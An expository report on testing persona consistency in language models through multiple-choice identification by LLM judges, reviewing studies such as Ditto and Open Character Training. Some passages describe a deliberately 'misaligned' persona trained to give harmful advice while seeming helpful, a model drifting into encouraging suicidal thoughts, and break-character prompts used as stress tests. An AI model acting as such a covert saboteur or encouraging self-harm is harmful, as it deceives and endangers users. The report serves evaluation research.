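# Measuring persona consistency in language models with multiple-choice identification tests and LLM judges

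## What the test is and what it is meant to measure

A persona identification test checks whether a language model stays in its assigned character. A second model reads the first model's output and picks the speaker from a short list. Researchers have run such tests on models playing fictional and historical people. The personality of a commercial AI assistant is a character in much the same sense.

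In an invented test item, a merchant offers double the usual fee if his ship can leave harbour tonight, and a model answers in character: "Fog's down on the bar, mate. Keep your double fee. She sails when I can see the buoy, and not a minute afore." A second model receives this reply and four descriptions, and has to choose the one that fits the speaker.

- Bess Tarrant, harbour pilot. Talks in clipped sea slang. Has refused to move a ship in fog since her brother drowned, whoever is paying.
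- Edmund Vane, shipowner. Formal and courteous. Counts every delay in money.
- Brother Osric, chaplain of the seamen's mission. Gentle, fond of parables.
- Tom Harker, deckhand, sixteen. Chatters, and rarely finishes a sentence.

The second model correctly picks Tarrant. The model that wrote the reply is the *role-player*, and the model that named the speaker is the *judge*. The four descriptions are the *candidates*, and the three wrong ones are *distractors*. A *persona*, or character, is the person or personality a model presents because its prompt or training calls for it.

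The judge may have picked Tarrant because she refuses to sail in fog, because of the words "mate" and "afore", or because she is the only person on the list who takes ships out of harbours. How well the correct pick measures persona consistency depends on which of these cues the judge used.

### Why a model's character needs checking

A language model estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use this to explain how a dialogue agent comes to have a character. Before the conversation, a developer adds a preamble that describes one of the speakers and includes some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as such a speaker plausibly would. On their account, the model is role-playing that speaker.

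Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare the model to an improviser, because they find the comparison with an actor who has studied a part misleading. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model that has agreed to think of an object doesn't settle on one, and instead gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the guesser gives up, is told the object, and then regenerates that last response, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues treat the character in the same way. At any point a range of characters fits the conversation so far (they call this a superposition), and each new line narrows the range. The preamble is short, and the conversation extends it and can overwrite it, so a user may lead the model into a very different character without meaning to. A persona of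 this kind lasts only as long as the text continues to support it, so the opening lines are weak evidence of whether it will last.

They were writing about base models, before any fine-tuning, and left open how far their account applies after further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend it to fine-tuned models. In their view, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Post-training seems to hold models to that character only weakly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the activations of three models that tracks how far a model is from its usual Assistant character, and saw models move along it during conversations. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B, talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, drifted until it encouraged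 suicidal thoughts.

Developers want to measure persona consistency because a model may not behave as they intend. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its assistant, and acknowledges that the model might not always live up to them. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that an assistant's character affects its surface behaviour as well as its apparent values, beliefs and ethics. A developer who retrains a model therefore needs to know which of these has changed. A test that measured only tone would miss a decline in judgement if the assistant stayed friendly. The developer's customers need this information too. Interconnects' post *Character training* complains that a new version of ChatGPT was released without evaluations of its changed behaviour, so other developers inherited undocumented differences.

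### Three properties under one name

Researchers use "persona consistency" for different properties that can vary independently. One is fit with the persona's description, better called *persona fidelity*. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines fidelity as the extent to which behaviour reflects the psychological and stylistic characteristics of the target persona. It separates fidelity from factual recall, since a reply can get every biographical detail right and still be out of character. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures fit with the description using a *prompt-to-line* score. A judge marks each line 1 if it is consistent with the prompt that describes the persona and 0 if it is not, and the score is the average of these marks.

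Abdulhai and colleagues' *line-to-line* score measures another property, agreement between turns. The judge compares every line after the first with all the lines before it and gives it a 1 only if it conflicts with none of them. Suppose Tarrant says in her second line that her father taught her the trade and in her seventh that she never met him. If the conversation has ten lines and no other conflict, the score is 8/9. The prompt-to-line score may still be perfect, because the description does not mention her father. A role-player can also be consistent from line to line but contradict her description, for example by making Tarrant timid throughout the conversation.

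Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICon*, define consistency more narrowly still, as the absence of contradiction in what a persona asserts. They exclude speaking style because it varies with the occasion, and values and personality because real people have traits that seem to conflict. This limit is sensible for their purpose of checking simulated survey and study participants, but it makes the score a poor guide to character. For example, a simulated pilot could refuse a bribe on Monday and take one on Tuesday without lowering her score, as long as the facts she stated agreed.

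Persona consistency also includes stability across situations, over time or under pressure. A mild check is to repeat questions. Kim and colleagues ask the persona ten demographic questions, then forty others, then the first ten again. To test beliefs, Abdulhai and colleagues write diagnostic questions about the persona, have a model infer the answers from the dialogue at each turn, and count how often these match the answers implied by the persona's description. In their example, a simulated patient with social anxiety warms to the idea of large gatherings midway through a conversation, which can happen without any line contradicting another.

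Pressure reveals failures that a short exchange would miss. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026), simulated adversaries challenged a model's authority, tried to confuse it or appealed to its sympathy. Models typically dropped their role after the fifth turn, and ethical violations were rare in the first three turns but much more frequent after the sixth. Length alone can also matter. *ContextEcho* (2026) describes a way to isolate its effect by giving a model the same 25 probes twice, once after a long coding session and once after filler in place of that session. The drift is the difference between the two average scores.

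In this report, *persona consistency* means that replies fit the character and one another across turns and situations. An identification item made from one reply tests only fidelity, meaning how well that reply fits the character compared with the other names on the list. To learn anything about consistency, a tester has to repeat the item at many points in a conversation and in different situations.

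### Style and commitments

*Style* is how a character speaks, including its vocabulary, tone, catchphrases and sentence form. *Commitments* are the character's values, beliefs, loyalties and limits of knowledge, and the decisions that follow from them. The idea that a character is more than a linguistic style is widely accepted; the survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point in terms of values, emotional regulation and goal-directed behaviour. But a text can convey a character's style without its commitments, or vice versa.

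The role-player might have answered the merchant's offer with, "Double fee, eh? Fog's nowt to me, mate. Cast off, and I'll have her over the bar afore the bell." This sounds like Tarrant, but she would never accept the offer. Or it might have written, "I must decline. Visibility over the bar is too poor, and no fee would alter that. We may depart once the buoy is in view." This is Tarrant's decision, made for her reason, but the voice could be Edmund Vane's. A judge that goes by style will name Tarrant for the first reply and perhaps Vane for the second, while a judge that goes by commitments should hesitate over the first and correctly name Tarrant for the second.

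The boundary between a character's way of talking and its principles is not perfectly sharp. Li and colleagues score a reply on how it frames the task, its stance towards the other person and its linguistic style. Stance can involve both, since bluntness is a way of talking, but a character who is never blunt with the weak may be acting on a principle.

A persona's limits of knowledge are a commitment that a model can easily break without changing its voice. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), a character who knows no Spanish hears someone speak it. The model understands the sentence but has to answer as someone who does not. In most of their replies, the open-weight models in the study used content that their characters could not perceive.

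A model playing a character may make a choice that suits the character even when the persona has little influence on it. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play the casts of 40 stories from a fixed point in the plot onwards, interviewed the characters along the way, and compared their choices with those the same model made once the persona had been removed from its prompt. A judge graded the interviews against the persona's traits, relations and knowledge, so they tested much more than manner of speech, and they showed the personas intact throughout. However, on about three choices in four, what the model did without the persona was already consistent with the persona, and the persona changed the outcome on fewer than one choice in five. When the two differed, the model without the persona was more cautious, and on about one choice in six it held back where the persona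 called for going ahead. A character's interview score did not predict how far the persona changed its choices.

### The forms a verdict can take

Researchers most often ask a judge to read a reply or a whole dialogue alongside the persona description and rate it with a number or a grade. A judge prompt in *OSPD* (2026) requires separate scores for stability of personality and values, coherence of knowledge, and continuity of style, and a dialogue passes only if all three reach 70. With a single overall score, a consistent style could make up for an unstable personality.

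In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies and chooses the one that fits the persona better. This method does not require a fixed scale, but the chosen reply may still fit the persona poorly.

An identification test reverses the question by showing the judge one text and several personas. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a small version, in which the judge reads two persona descriptions and a response, then answers A, B or neither. Without the third option, the judge would have to pick a persona even when the response fits neither. The wording of the prompt also matters. This one tells the judge to look for roles, expertise, topics and professional identity markers. Both rewritten replies about the fog would satisfy it, since both plainly come from someone who decides when ships sail.

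In the reverse format, a *response-selection test*, the model under test receives a character and several replies and picks the one that the character would give. This measures whether the model can recognise the character, but not whether it can play the character. Most of the open-weight models tested in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* correctly identified what their character could perceive, and then wrote replies that ignored it.

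The formats are fairly easy to convert into one another. Li and colleagues took multiple-choice items from SocialBench, an earlier role-play benchmark, and paired each item's profile with each candidate response so that a judge could score one pair at a time.

### Why identification, and what it can be used on

Role-play has no single right answer. Older automatic scores compare a reply with a reference text, but a good reply may share almost no wording with it. Human raters can handle this, but Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, object that human rating is too expensive for comparing many models and varies too much for others to reproduce. Ratings from a language model are cheap, but they make scoring subjective again, which is the reason Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, give for turning to multiple-choice identification.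 The tester knows the right name before the judge starts reading, so anyone can mark the result.

The test can score only the name the judge chooses. Xiong's *Psychometrically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Personas* classifies role identification under reliability (whether a measurement repeats) and external validity (whether it holds outside the test). An answer key helps with reliability, but it does not show that the judge used the character's values to choose the name.

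The same test can compare either role-players or judges. Lu and colleagues evaluated Ditto, their method for training role-players, by keeping the judge fixed and comparing the share of correct picks across role-players. PersonaEval instead compares judges by their share of correct picks on human-authored text from novels, scripts and video transcripts. Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge that cannot tell who is speaking should not grade how well the part is played. This minimum requirement is hard to dispute, though a judge could meet it by recognizing style alone.

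For a line from a novel, the answer key records which character spoke it, as the author decided. For a line from a role-player, the key records only which character the tester asked for, and the test is meant to find out whether the role-player portrayed that character. A wrong pick may then result from a bad performance or a bad judge, and the score alone can't show which. Using human-written text rules out a bad performance, provided that the passage contains enough to identify the speaker. Success on that text may not carry over to role-play, however, because a judge that can follow a novelist's dialogue may still be fooled by a model's imitation of it.

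## What an identification score measures

Lu and colleagues released their four-way identification test with Ditto in January 2024. The role-players and judge used in the test are long out of date, so the scores don't show how current models perform. The design still matters because later researchers have reused it and the published details are enough to work out what a correct pick depends on.

### The test in Ditto

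The test set, WikiRoleEval, covers 100 characters drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata, 53 in English and 47 in Chinese. None of them appears in Ditto's training data. Each character has one conversation of about five turns, for a total of 498 turns. The role-player receives only a short introduction, such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England", and has to draw on its pre-training for everything else.

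Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo pairs of character profiles and prompted it to write questions that one character could answer and the other could not, because of the second character's era, occupation or knowledge. A conversation therefore includes some questions that suit the character and some that do not. For example, Edward III gets a question about how his reforms shaped the English Parliament, which he can answer. He also gets one about his stance, while in office, on Australia's part in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which a good role-player will decline to answer.

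The judge, again GPT-4-Turbo, reads the dialogue and picks from four candidates, each described by a name and the opening of a biography. In the example Lu and colleagues print, the candidates are Edward III, Princess Anne, a French chemist and a Chinese film actress. They ran the judge three times for each judgement, at a temperature of 0.2 (a low setting that makes answers vary little), and took the majority verdict. The instructions in their code repository describe averaging the three runs instead. Both methods reduce random variation, but neither corrects a consistent bias in the judge.

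In the printed example, a mask covers the line that assigns the character but not the user's question, which mentions "your reign" and the English Parliament. Edward is the only one of the four candidates who reigned, so a judge could pick him without reading the reply. The replies can also contain his name. The role-player's answer to the question about Australia begins "As Edward III of England", and Lu and colleagues describe no step that removes names from replies. When they generated Ditto's training dialogues, they told the model not to keep restating its name, but the other role-players in the comparison had no such instruction.

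They do not mention shuffling the candidates either, and the printed example lists the correct one first. If that were the usual order, a judge biased towards the first option would have raised every role-player's score. Zhou and colleagues randomised the order in PersonaEval for this reason.

Lu and colleagues don't report a simple control in which the judge sees only the questions and its correct picks are counted. The replies must have mattered to some extent, since every role-player faced the same questions and their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.92. The published scores don't explain the failures. A general chatbot may have said that it was an AI assistant and had no reign to discuss, or it may have played along with a question meant for an Australian politician. If so, the test mostly detected whether the model spoke as its character at all.

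### High identity, low knowledge

Lu and colleagues also scored the same conversations on knowledge and rejection. For knowledge, the judge received relevant facts from the character's profile and graded the accuracy of each answer out of 10. For rejection, people first marked which questions lay outside the character's knowledge, and the judge then decided whether the role-player had declined to answer them. Rejection comes closest of the three scores to testing a character's commitments, which include the limits of its knowledge.

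| Role-player | Identity | Knowledge (of 10) | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.70 | 7.33 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 7.62 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.92 | 8.33 | 0.91 |
| CharacterGLM | 0.75 | 4.73 | 0.80 |
| Xingchen | 0.85 | 5.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 1.8B, before Ditto | 0.60 | 3.13 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 1.8B, after Ditto | 0.78 | 3.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 72B, before Ditto | 0.54 | 4.92 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 72B, after Ditto | 0.90 | 6.64 | 0.82 |

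CharacterGLM, a system built for role-play, scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Turbo on identity and far lower on knowledge. The identity gap of 0.05 is weak evidence. If the judge gave one verdict per character, a score of 0.75 from 100 characters has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap this small could easily be chance. Xingchen, also built for role-play, is stronger evidence of the same pattern, since it scored 0.15 higher than GPT-4-Turbo on identity and 1.43 lower on knowledge. The most striking case is the smallest Qwen model, which after training was at least as recognisable as GPT-4-Turbo, with about half its knowledge score.

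Qwen-Max scored high on both identity and knowledge, but a judge evidently did not need accurate answers to name the speaker. A false claim about the Hundred Years' War still points to Edward III when the alternatives are a chemist and a film actress.

A smaller experiment supports this. Lu and colleagues had the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model play the test characters with and without their full profiles in its prompt. The profile raised knowledge from 3.77 to 4.40 and rejection from 0.73 to 0.79, but identity only from 0.76 to 0.77. The same model had scored 0.60 on identity when it received only the one-line introduction. The profile experiment used the prompt from Ditto's data generation, which also includes instructions to answer according to the character's identity and stay in role. Those instructions probably explain most of the rise from 0.60 to 0.76. If so, they raised the model's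 identity score far more than giving it the full profile did.

Later papers use the test as a standard measure. *ERABAL* (2024), which trains role-players to respect the boundaries of their characters, describes WikiRoleEval's three scores as a comprehensive evaluation. *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024) applies WikiRoleEval to another role-player, SimsChat, and adds human evaluation. SimsChat scored 0.91 for role consistency in the automatic evaluation and 0.92 in the human one, Ditto scored 0.90 and 0.89, and GPT-4 scored 0.81 and 0.78. The two evaluations ranked the six systems that have both scores in the same order, and never differed by more than 0.06. This agreement is somewhat reassuring about the judge but less so about the test, because people who see the same revealing questions and dissimilar candidates can take the same shortcuts as the judge.

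The name "identity consistency" does not always refer to a score from an identification test. *From Facts to Personas* (2026), a paper on making models forget particular roles, uses it for a judge's rating from 0 to 10 of how faithful a response is to the character's background and stated worldview. The judge is not shown any other candidate characters. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so scores with this name are not comparable across these papers.

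### What weak teachers could pass on

In Ditto's normal training, a model writes practice dialogues using the character's profile, then trains on them with most of the profile removed. To find out where the improvement came from, Lu and colleagues separated the roles of teacher, which writes the dialogues, and student, which trains on them. They tried every pairing of teacher and student among Qwen models of four sizes, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and compared each student's test scores with its teacher's. The teacher kept the profiles during the test, while the student had only the one-line introductions.

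Every student scored higher than its teacher on identity, including those taught by the smallest model, but lower on knowledge and rejection. A stronger teacher improved a small student's knowledge score only slightly, whereas a larger student scored higher on knowledge than a smaller one given the same training data. The largest student, when taught by the 1.8-billion-parameter model, scored about as high on knowledge as the 7-billion-parameter model trained on its own dialogues.

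The comparison on knowledge is not quite fair, because the teacher could look up the facts and the students had to remember them. The students had the same disadvantage on identity and still did better than the teacher, so the judge can't have been relying mainly on the detail in the profiles.

None of the test characters appeared in the training dialogues, so a student could not have learned Edward III's opinions or turns of phrase from its teacher. It could have learned habits that suit any character, such as answering in the first person, referring to its own life and times, and refusing to step out of the role. Lu and colleagues similarly conclude that models easily learn the role-playing format even from poor demonstrations. Training may instead draw out what a model already knows about how Edward would speak, which is closer to the idea behind Ditto. The two explanations are hard to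 separate with these scores, and doing so would require a test that varies a character's voice and decisions independently. Under either explanation, a gain in identity does not show that the student became better at deciding as the king would.

### Identifying a trained assistant

Maiya and colleagues (2025) applied identification to the personality of an AI assistant, which has no biography that could reveal the answer. They trained three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on each of 11 personas. Most are ways of speaking or dealing with people, such as sarcastic, poetic, nonchalant and remorseful. Maiya and colleagues single out three as more directly concerned with values: one that puts humanity's flourishing first, one that loves all living beings, and a "misaligned" one that gives harmful advice while pretending to be helpful.

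Each persona starts from a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. In the first stage of training, distillation, a larger model writes responses while following the constitution, and the student learns to prefer these to its own. In the second stage, introspection, the student writes reflections on its own character, talks with a copy of itself, and then trains on the resulting text.

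The judge is a small language model trained as a classifier. It reads one response and gives a probability for each of the 11 personas. Maiya and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the three models because the models expressed the same persona differently. They trained the classifiers on responses from both stages of their own persona training and from two rival methods. One rival puts the constitution in the prompt, and the other, activation steering, pushes the model's internal activations in a direction associated with the persona.

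The researchers then tried to make the models break character by repeating the same 500 user prompts with one of eight instructions added, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." Models that got their persona from a prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant, and the classifier could no longer identify their persona. Personas created by steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fully trained models were the easiest to recognise on average.

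In a milder test, the original, untrained model answered a prompt, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The earlier answer pulls the trained model back towards ordinary assistant behaviour. Maiya and colleagues scored the second response with F1, which combines two proportions: the share of responses labelled with a persona that came from it, and the share of that persona's responses that received the label. A perfect score is 1. With distillation alone, Llama scored 0.79, Qwen 0.66 and Gemma 0.84. Adding introspection raised the scores to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

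These are large gains, and Ditto's test barely measures whether a persona persists when the context works against it. But five of the eight instructions to break character mention style. One calls for a "neutral, natural tone and style", and another tells the model to ignore earlier stylistic instructions. If the loving assistant complied by dropping its endearments but kept its concern for the user, the classifier might well count this as a loss of character. A sarcastic assistant that ignored the request and kept joking would score better, even though it had disobeyed the user. The classifier had also trained on responses to the same 500 prompts, so similarities to those responses may have helped it identify the persona.

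Maiya and colleagues write that their evaluations have to put the manner of responses ahead of the content. In their opening example, they asked Llama, under five personas, where to buy steroids. The caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one talked of rivers carving stone. They report that all five refused, as the original model had. A classifier that told all five apart would therefore not have detected a difference in what the assistants were willing to do. Maiya and colleagues regard the different manners as expressions of deeper apparent values, and perhaps they are.

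#### Inferring a trait without an answer key

Their other use of identification has no correct answer. A system prompt gives the model two traits to choose from, drawn from about 150 single words such as "pedantic" and "supportive". The model has to adopt one without saying which, and answer an ordinary user's message. A judge then decides from the response which trait the model chose. Maiya and colleagues used 25,000 of these verdicts to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A trait's score rises when the judge decides that the model chose it over another.

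The method doesn't rely on a model's description of itself, a known weak point of personality questionnaires for language models. It can also separate similar personas. For example, training for human flourishing made Llama favour ethical traits more and sycophantic ones less than training for love did. The three models began with rather different preferences, but the average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

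Without an answer key, though, nobody can separate the model's choice from the judge's reading of it. If the judge tends to mistake "methodical" for "pedantic", the ratings will record a preference for pedantry. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the same model that had written the responses for the first stage of training. If it associates "gentle" with a particular style, the students may have learned that style from its responses, and it may then have rated their replies as gentle for using it. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based judgements could be biased and circular, and recommend human raters and a second judge as checks.

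#### The persona that hides its malice

The misaligned persona is the hardest to identify, because a model that plays it well should sound like a different persona. When a user says that she has had enough of her husband, the misaligned Llama sympathises, suggests that people often stay married out of habit, and offers to explore whether there is any real justification for continuing the marriage. A judge who saw only this reply might easily choose the loving assistant. Maiya and colleagues contrast it with another misaligned model's reply to the same message, which suggested hiring a hitman. That reply would be far easier to identify, but it is a much worse portrayal of a covert saboteur.

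We can't tell from the F1 scores how well the classifier did on the misaligned persona, because Maiya and colleagues report them as averages over all 11 personas. If the other ten scored a perfect 1 and the misaligned one 0.45, the average would still be 0.95. Even a high score for the misaligned persona wouldn't necessarily show that the classifier had detected sabotage, because a classifier trained on thousands of responses can recognise a persona by a favourite phrase or a typical length.

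Results by persona are available for the two-trait test. The misaligned Llama scored as more argumentative and less remorseful than before. Many harmless people are argumentative, so this is weak evidence of bad intent.

The clearest sign came from tests that don't measure manner. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the misaligned persona lowered Llama's score from 45.9% to 34.1%, Qwen's from 54.7% to 35.6% and Gemma's from 43.9% to 35.8%. With the loving persona, Llama's score barely changed, Gemma's rose slightly and Qwen's fell about seven points. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the misaligned persona lowered Llama's score from 67.4% to 53.9% but barely changed the other two scores. Maiya and colleagues think the losses may be by design, since the constitution encourages advice that is plausible but misleading. Ordinary tests of right and wrong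 answers thus detected a trait that the persona is meant to hide in conversation.

### Distinguishable or faithful

An identification score depends on the role-player, the judge and the candidate set. If Edward's grandson Richard II replaces the chemist as a candidate, the same answer about Parliament becomes harder to attribute. A weaker judge may also lower the score, even though the role-player has not changed. A statement that a model "scored 0.90 on identity" is therefore incomplete unless it also identifies the judge and the candidate set.

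The score measures *distinguishability*, which is how well the judge can use the text to tell the intended character from the other candidates. Because this depends on who the other candidates are and fidelity does not, the two can differ even when the judge is perfect.

An ideal judge that considers every candidate equally likely before reading will name Bess Tarrant, the harbour pilot, whenever the text is more probable coming from her than from any of the others, however improbable it is in itself. In the reply where she accepts the double fee and sails into the fog, she still speaks in her usual dialect. If that dialect is a hundred times as likely from Tarrant as from Vane, the courteous shipowner, and the decision to sail is ten times as likely from Vane as from Tarrant, then the odds are 100 to 10, or ten to one, in favour of Tarrant, assuming the two cues are independent. The judge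 gives the decision its full weight and still correctly names Tarrant as the assigned character, even though the role-player has broken the one commitment that defines her.

A judge can identify the speaker of a whole conversation from one telltale phrase. A model playing a monarch might say "during my reign" in its first answer and then describe a childhood in Sydney in its fourth. If the other options are a chemist and an actress, the first answer may be enough for the judge to pick the monarch, even though the fourth doesn't fit. The more text a judge reads at once, the more chances it has to find such a phrase, so a long transcript can be easy to identify and still be full of contradictions. A correct pick shows only that the evidence for this speaker outweighed the evidence for the others.

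A faithful reply can also be misidentified. If someone asks Tarrant the time and she says "Gone six", the reply may be fully in character, but the deckhand could have said it too, so a wrong pick isn't the role-player's fault. Good dialogue contains plenty of lines like this, and a role-player that avoided them to be recognised would become tiresome.

#### Caricature

The obvious way for a model to get its persona recognised more often is to exaggerate it. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) studies caricature in GPT-4's simulations of people from different demographic groups. Following earlier writing on visual caricature, it defines a caricature as a portrayal that captures true differences between its subject and others (*individuation*) and exaggerates them. By this definition, a caricature makes its subject easier to identify.

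Cheng and colleagues' individuation score is a small identification test. For each persona and topic, GPT-4 wrote 100 texts as that persona and 100 as a "person". A classifier trained on 80% of the texts sorted the rest into the two groups, with a chance level of 0.5. When GPT-4 answered survey questions in an interview format, accuracy was above 0.95 for every persona, so the score was useless for comparing them, as Cheng and colleagues point out. It could not distinguish a persona that had a reasonable influence on an answer from one that dominated it.

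So they measured exaggeration separately. They first collected texts by the persona with no topic, and texts on the topic by the unspecified person. They found the words that distinguish the two sets and used them to define a direction between "all persona" and "all topic" in a numerical representation of meaning. The exaggeration score of a simulation is

(a − b) / (c − b),

where a is the average similarity of its texts to the persona end of that direction, b is the same figure for the unspecified person writing on the topic, and c is the figure for the persona writing on no topic. A score near 0 means that the replies read like anyone's remarks on the subject. A score near 1 means that they read like the persona talking about itself, with the subject all but gone.

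In simulated posts to an online forum, the average exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, the "nonbinary person" wrote mainly about identity, while the "person" wrote about the topic. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so an identification item with an open-ended prompt will tend to produce a caricature of the character. A low caricature score doesn't guarantee a good portrayal, since the simulated women's posts scored low but still contained gender stereotypes.

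The same pattern appeared in a trained assistant. Under activation steering, the sarcastic Llama answered a question about vaccines with a run of capitals and a hyphenated string of insults that barely formed a sentence. Maiya and colleagues describe steered responses as certainly in character, but sometimes exaggerated and incoherent. Steering had done well in the classifier's test for Llama and Gemma, but when a judge compared coherence, it preferred the fully trained models to the steered ones 78% of the time for Llama and 82% for Gemma. Neither paper varied exaggeration on its own, so how much it raises identification accuracy is unknown. Still, it does seem to raise it, which makes identification a risky target for training. If a developer rewarded Tarrant for being recognised, the pilot could soon overuse "mate" and bring up fog in answers to unrelated questions.

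### Scoring a conversation in stretches

A single multiple-choice answer based on a whole transcript can't show when the model began to slip out of character. Ditto's conversations are also short for detecting such slips, at about five turns. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* used simulated adversaries to pressure models over many turns, and the models typically dropped their role after the fifth turn.

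A tester can fix this problem by dividing a longer conversation into stretches and having the judge identify the speaker of each one separately. Cheng and colleagues suggest something similar for caricature, scoring each part of a long simulation separately. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations of 20 turns and divides each into four stretches of five. The judge names the right character in 94 of the first stretches, 91 of the second, 78 of the third and 60 of the fourth, which indicates drift. Shown the full transcripts, the same judge might have been right 95 times, because the opening turns would have been enough to identify the character.

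The decline is evidence that the persona is fading only if the judge sees each stretch without the earlier ones and the stretches are of similar length, since more text makes identification easier. The order of the questions matters even more. If the conversation begins with the harbour and ends with the weather, the score will fall because the later questions bring out less of the character. A tester can avoid this by rotating the questions so that each one appears early in some conversations and late in others. The tester can also ask the role-player the late questions in a fresh conversation. If the character is recognisable there but not at turn 18, the preceding conversation is the likely cause. Running the judge on the user's lines alone would show how often it can identify the character without the role-player's replies.

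Recording which wrong character the judge picks can help show how the role-play is drifting. If the judge increasingly mistakes Tarrant for the chaplain, the role-player may be growing gentler with a sympathetic user. The most common drift is probably back to the ordinary assistant, but the judge can't report it when the only options are four townspeople. Adding the model's default personality as a candidate would fix that. Cheng and colleagues' individuation score already uses the default personality as its point of comparison, whereas Maiya and colleagues' classifier has to assign even a plain, characterless reply to one of the 11 personas.

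A steady score doesn't show which of a persona's traits have stayed the same. Tarrant could refuse the merchant's money in the first stretch and accept it in the last, and the judge might still identify her both times if she kept the same dialect. To catch this, the tester has to repeat the merchant's offer in every stretch and record her decision as well as the judge's answer.

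## How the candidates set the difficulty

A tester can raise or lower an identification score by changing only the list of candidates. Suppose the judge reads Tarrant's refusal to sail in fog, and the other candidates are a Roman senator, an astronaut and a television chef. Only Tarrant takes ships out of harbours, so the judge will be right every time, even if it ignores her character. If a second pilot from the same port replaces the chef, the topic still rules out two candidates, and a judge that guesses between the pilots will be right half the time. If all three of the other candidates are pilots, the topic rules out nobody, and a guess will be right 25% of the time.

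A real test set will probably mix both kinds of list. If half the items are like the first list and half are like the second, a judge that ignores character will score 75%.

### Correcting for guessing

The usual correction assumes that the judge knows the speaker in some share s of the items and guesses evenly among all k candidates in the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives

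s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With four candidates, an accuracy of 0.75 becomes 0.50/0.75, or 0.67. A judge at chance gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 1, regardless of the number of candidates.

The formula stops working when some distractors are less plausible than others. The judge that scored 75% above had no information about anyone's character, yet its corrected score implies that it recognised the speaker two-thirds of the time. Where the topic left two candidates, the true chance level was 1/2, and where it left one, the chance level was 1. Neither figure can be calculated from the length of the list. In Ditto's four-way test, the lowest identity score was 0.51, which becomes 0.35 after correction and suggests modest success. If the questions ruled out two candidates in every item, guessing between the other two would score about the same as the original 0.51.

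### The signal-detection measure

The correction also treats recognition as all or nothing, whereas a judge may find one candidate a slightly better fit than another. Researchers on perception and memory have a measure for this kind of choice, called d′ ("d-prime"). Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, give the standard calculation. Each candidate produces an impression of fit that varies randomly. For a wrong candidate, the impression comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the right candidate, the mean is d′ instead of 0. The judge picks the candidate with the strongest impression, so with M candidates the probability of a correct pick is

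P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx,

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. For each strength x that the right candidate's impression might have, the formula multiplies the likelihood of that strength by the probability that all M − 1 wrong candidates fall below it, and then adds up the results.

In the table, 75% correct with four candidates corresponds to a d′ of 1.68. A judge with the same d′ would score about 88% with two candidates and 57% with ten. Starting from the same 75%, the guessing formula predicts 83% with two candidates and 70% with ten.

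Results from medical exam questions fall between the predictions of the guessing formula and d′. *CLEAR* (2026) tested models on questions with different numbers of wrong options. On one question set, Llama 3.1 8B got 77.4% right with one wrong option and 60.6% with three. Given the 77.4%, the guessing formula predicts 66% with three wrong options, and d′ predicts 57%.

The d′ calculation assumes that the impressions the candidates make on the judge vary independently and that the judge isn't biased toward any option, according to R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*. It also treats all wrong candidates as interchangeable, the assumption a persona list is most likely to violate. For example, if the correct persona is a pilot and the wrong candidates are another pilot and two implausible personas, the four-option list behaves like a list of two.

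In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) tested these assumptions on Laya, a small model that reads a text and chooses among written options. They compared the correct option with each rival separately, then used the results to predict the model's errors on the full list. The strength of the strongest rival predicted errors better than the number of rivals that beat the correct option (0.83 to 0.96 against 0.75 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Adding options also increased the model's preference for the correct option over a fixed rival, so its evaluation of one option depended on the others. These results come from one small model and synthetic text, and the effects may be larger or smaller in an LLM judge. Still, a tester who reports d′ should check that the distractors are about equally hard.

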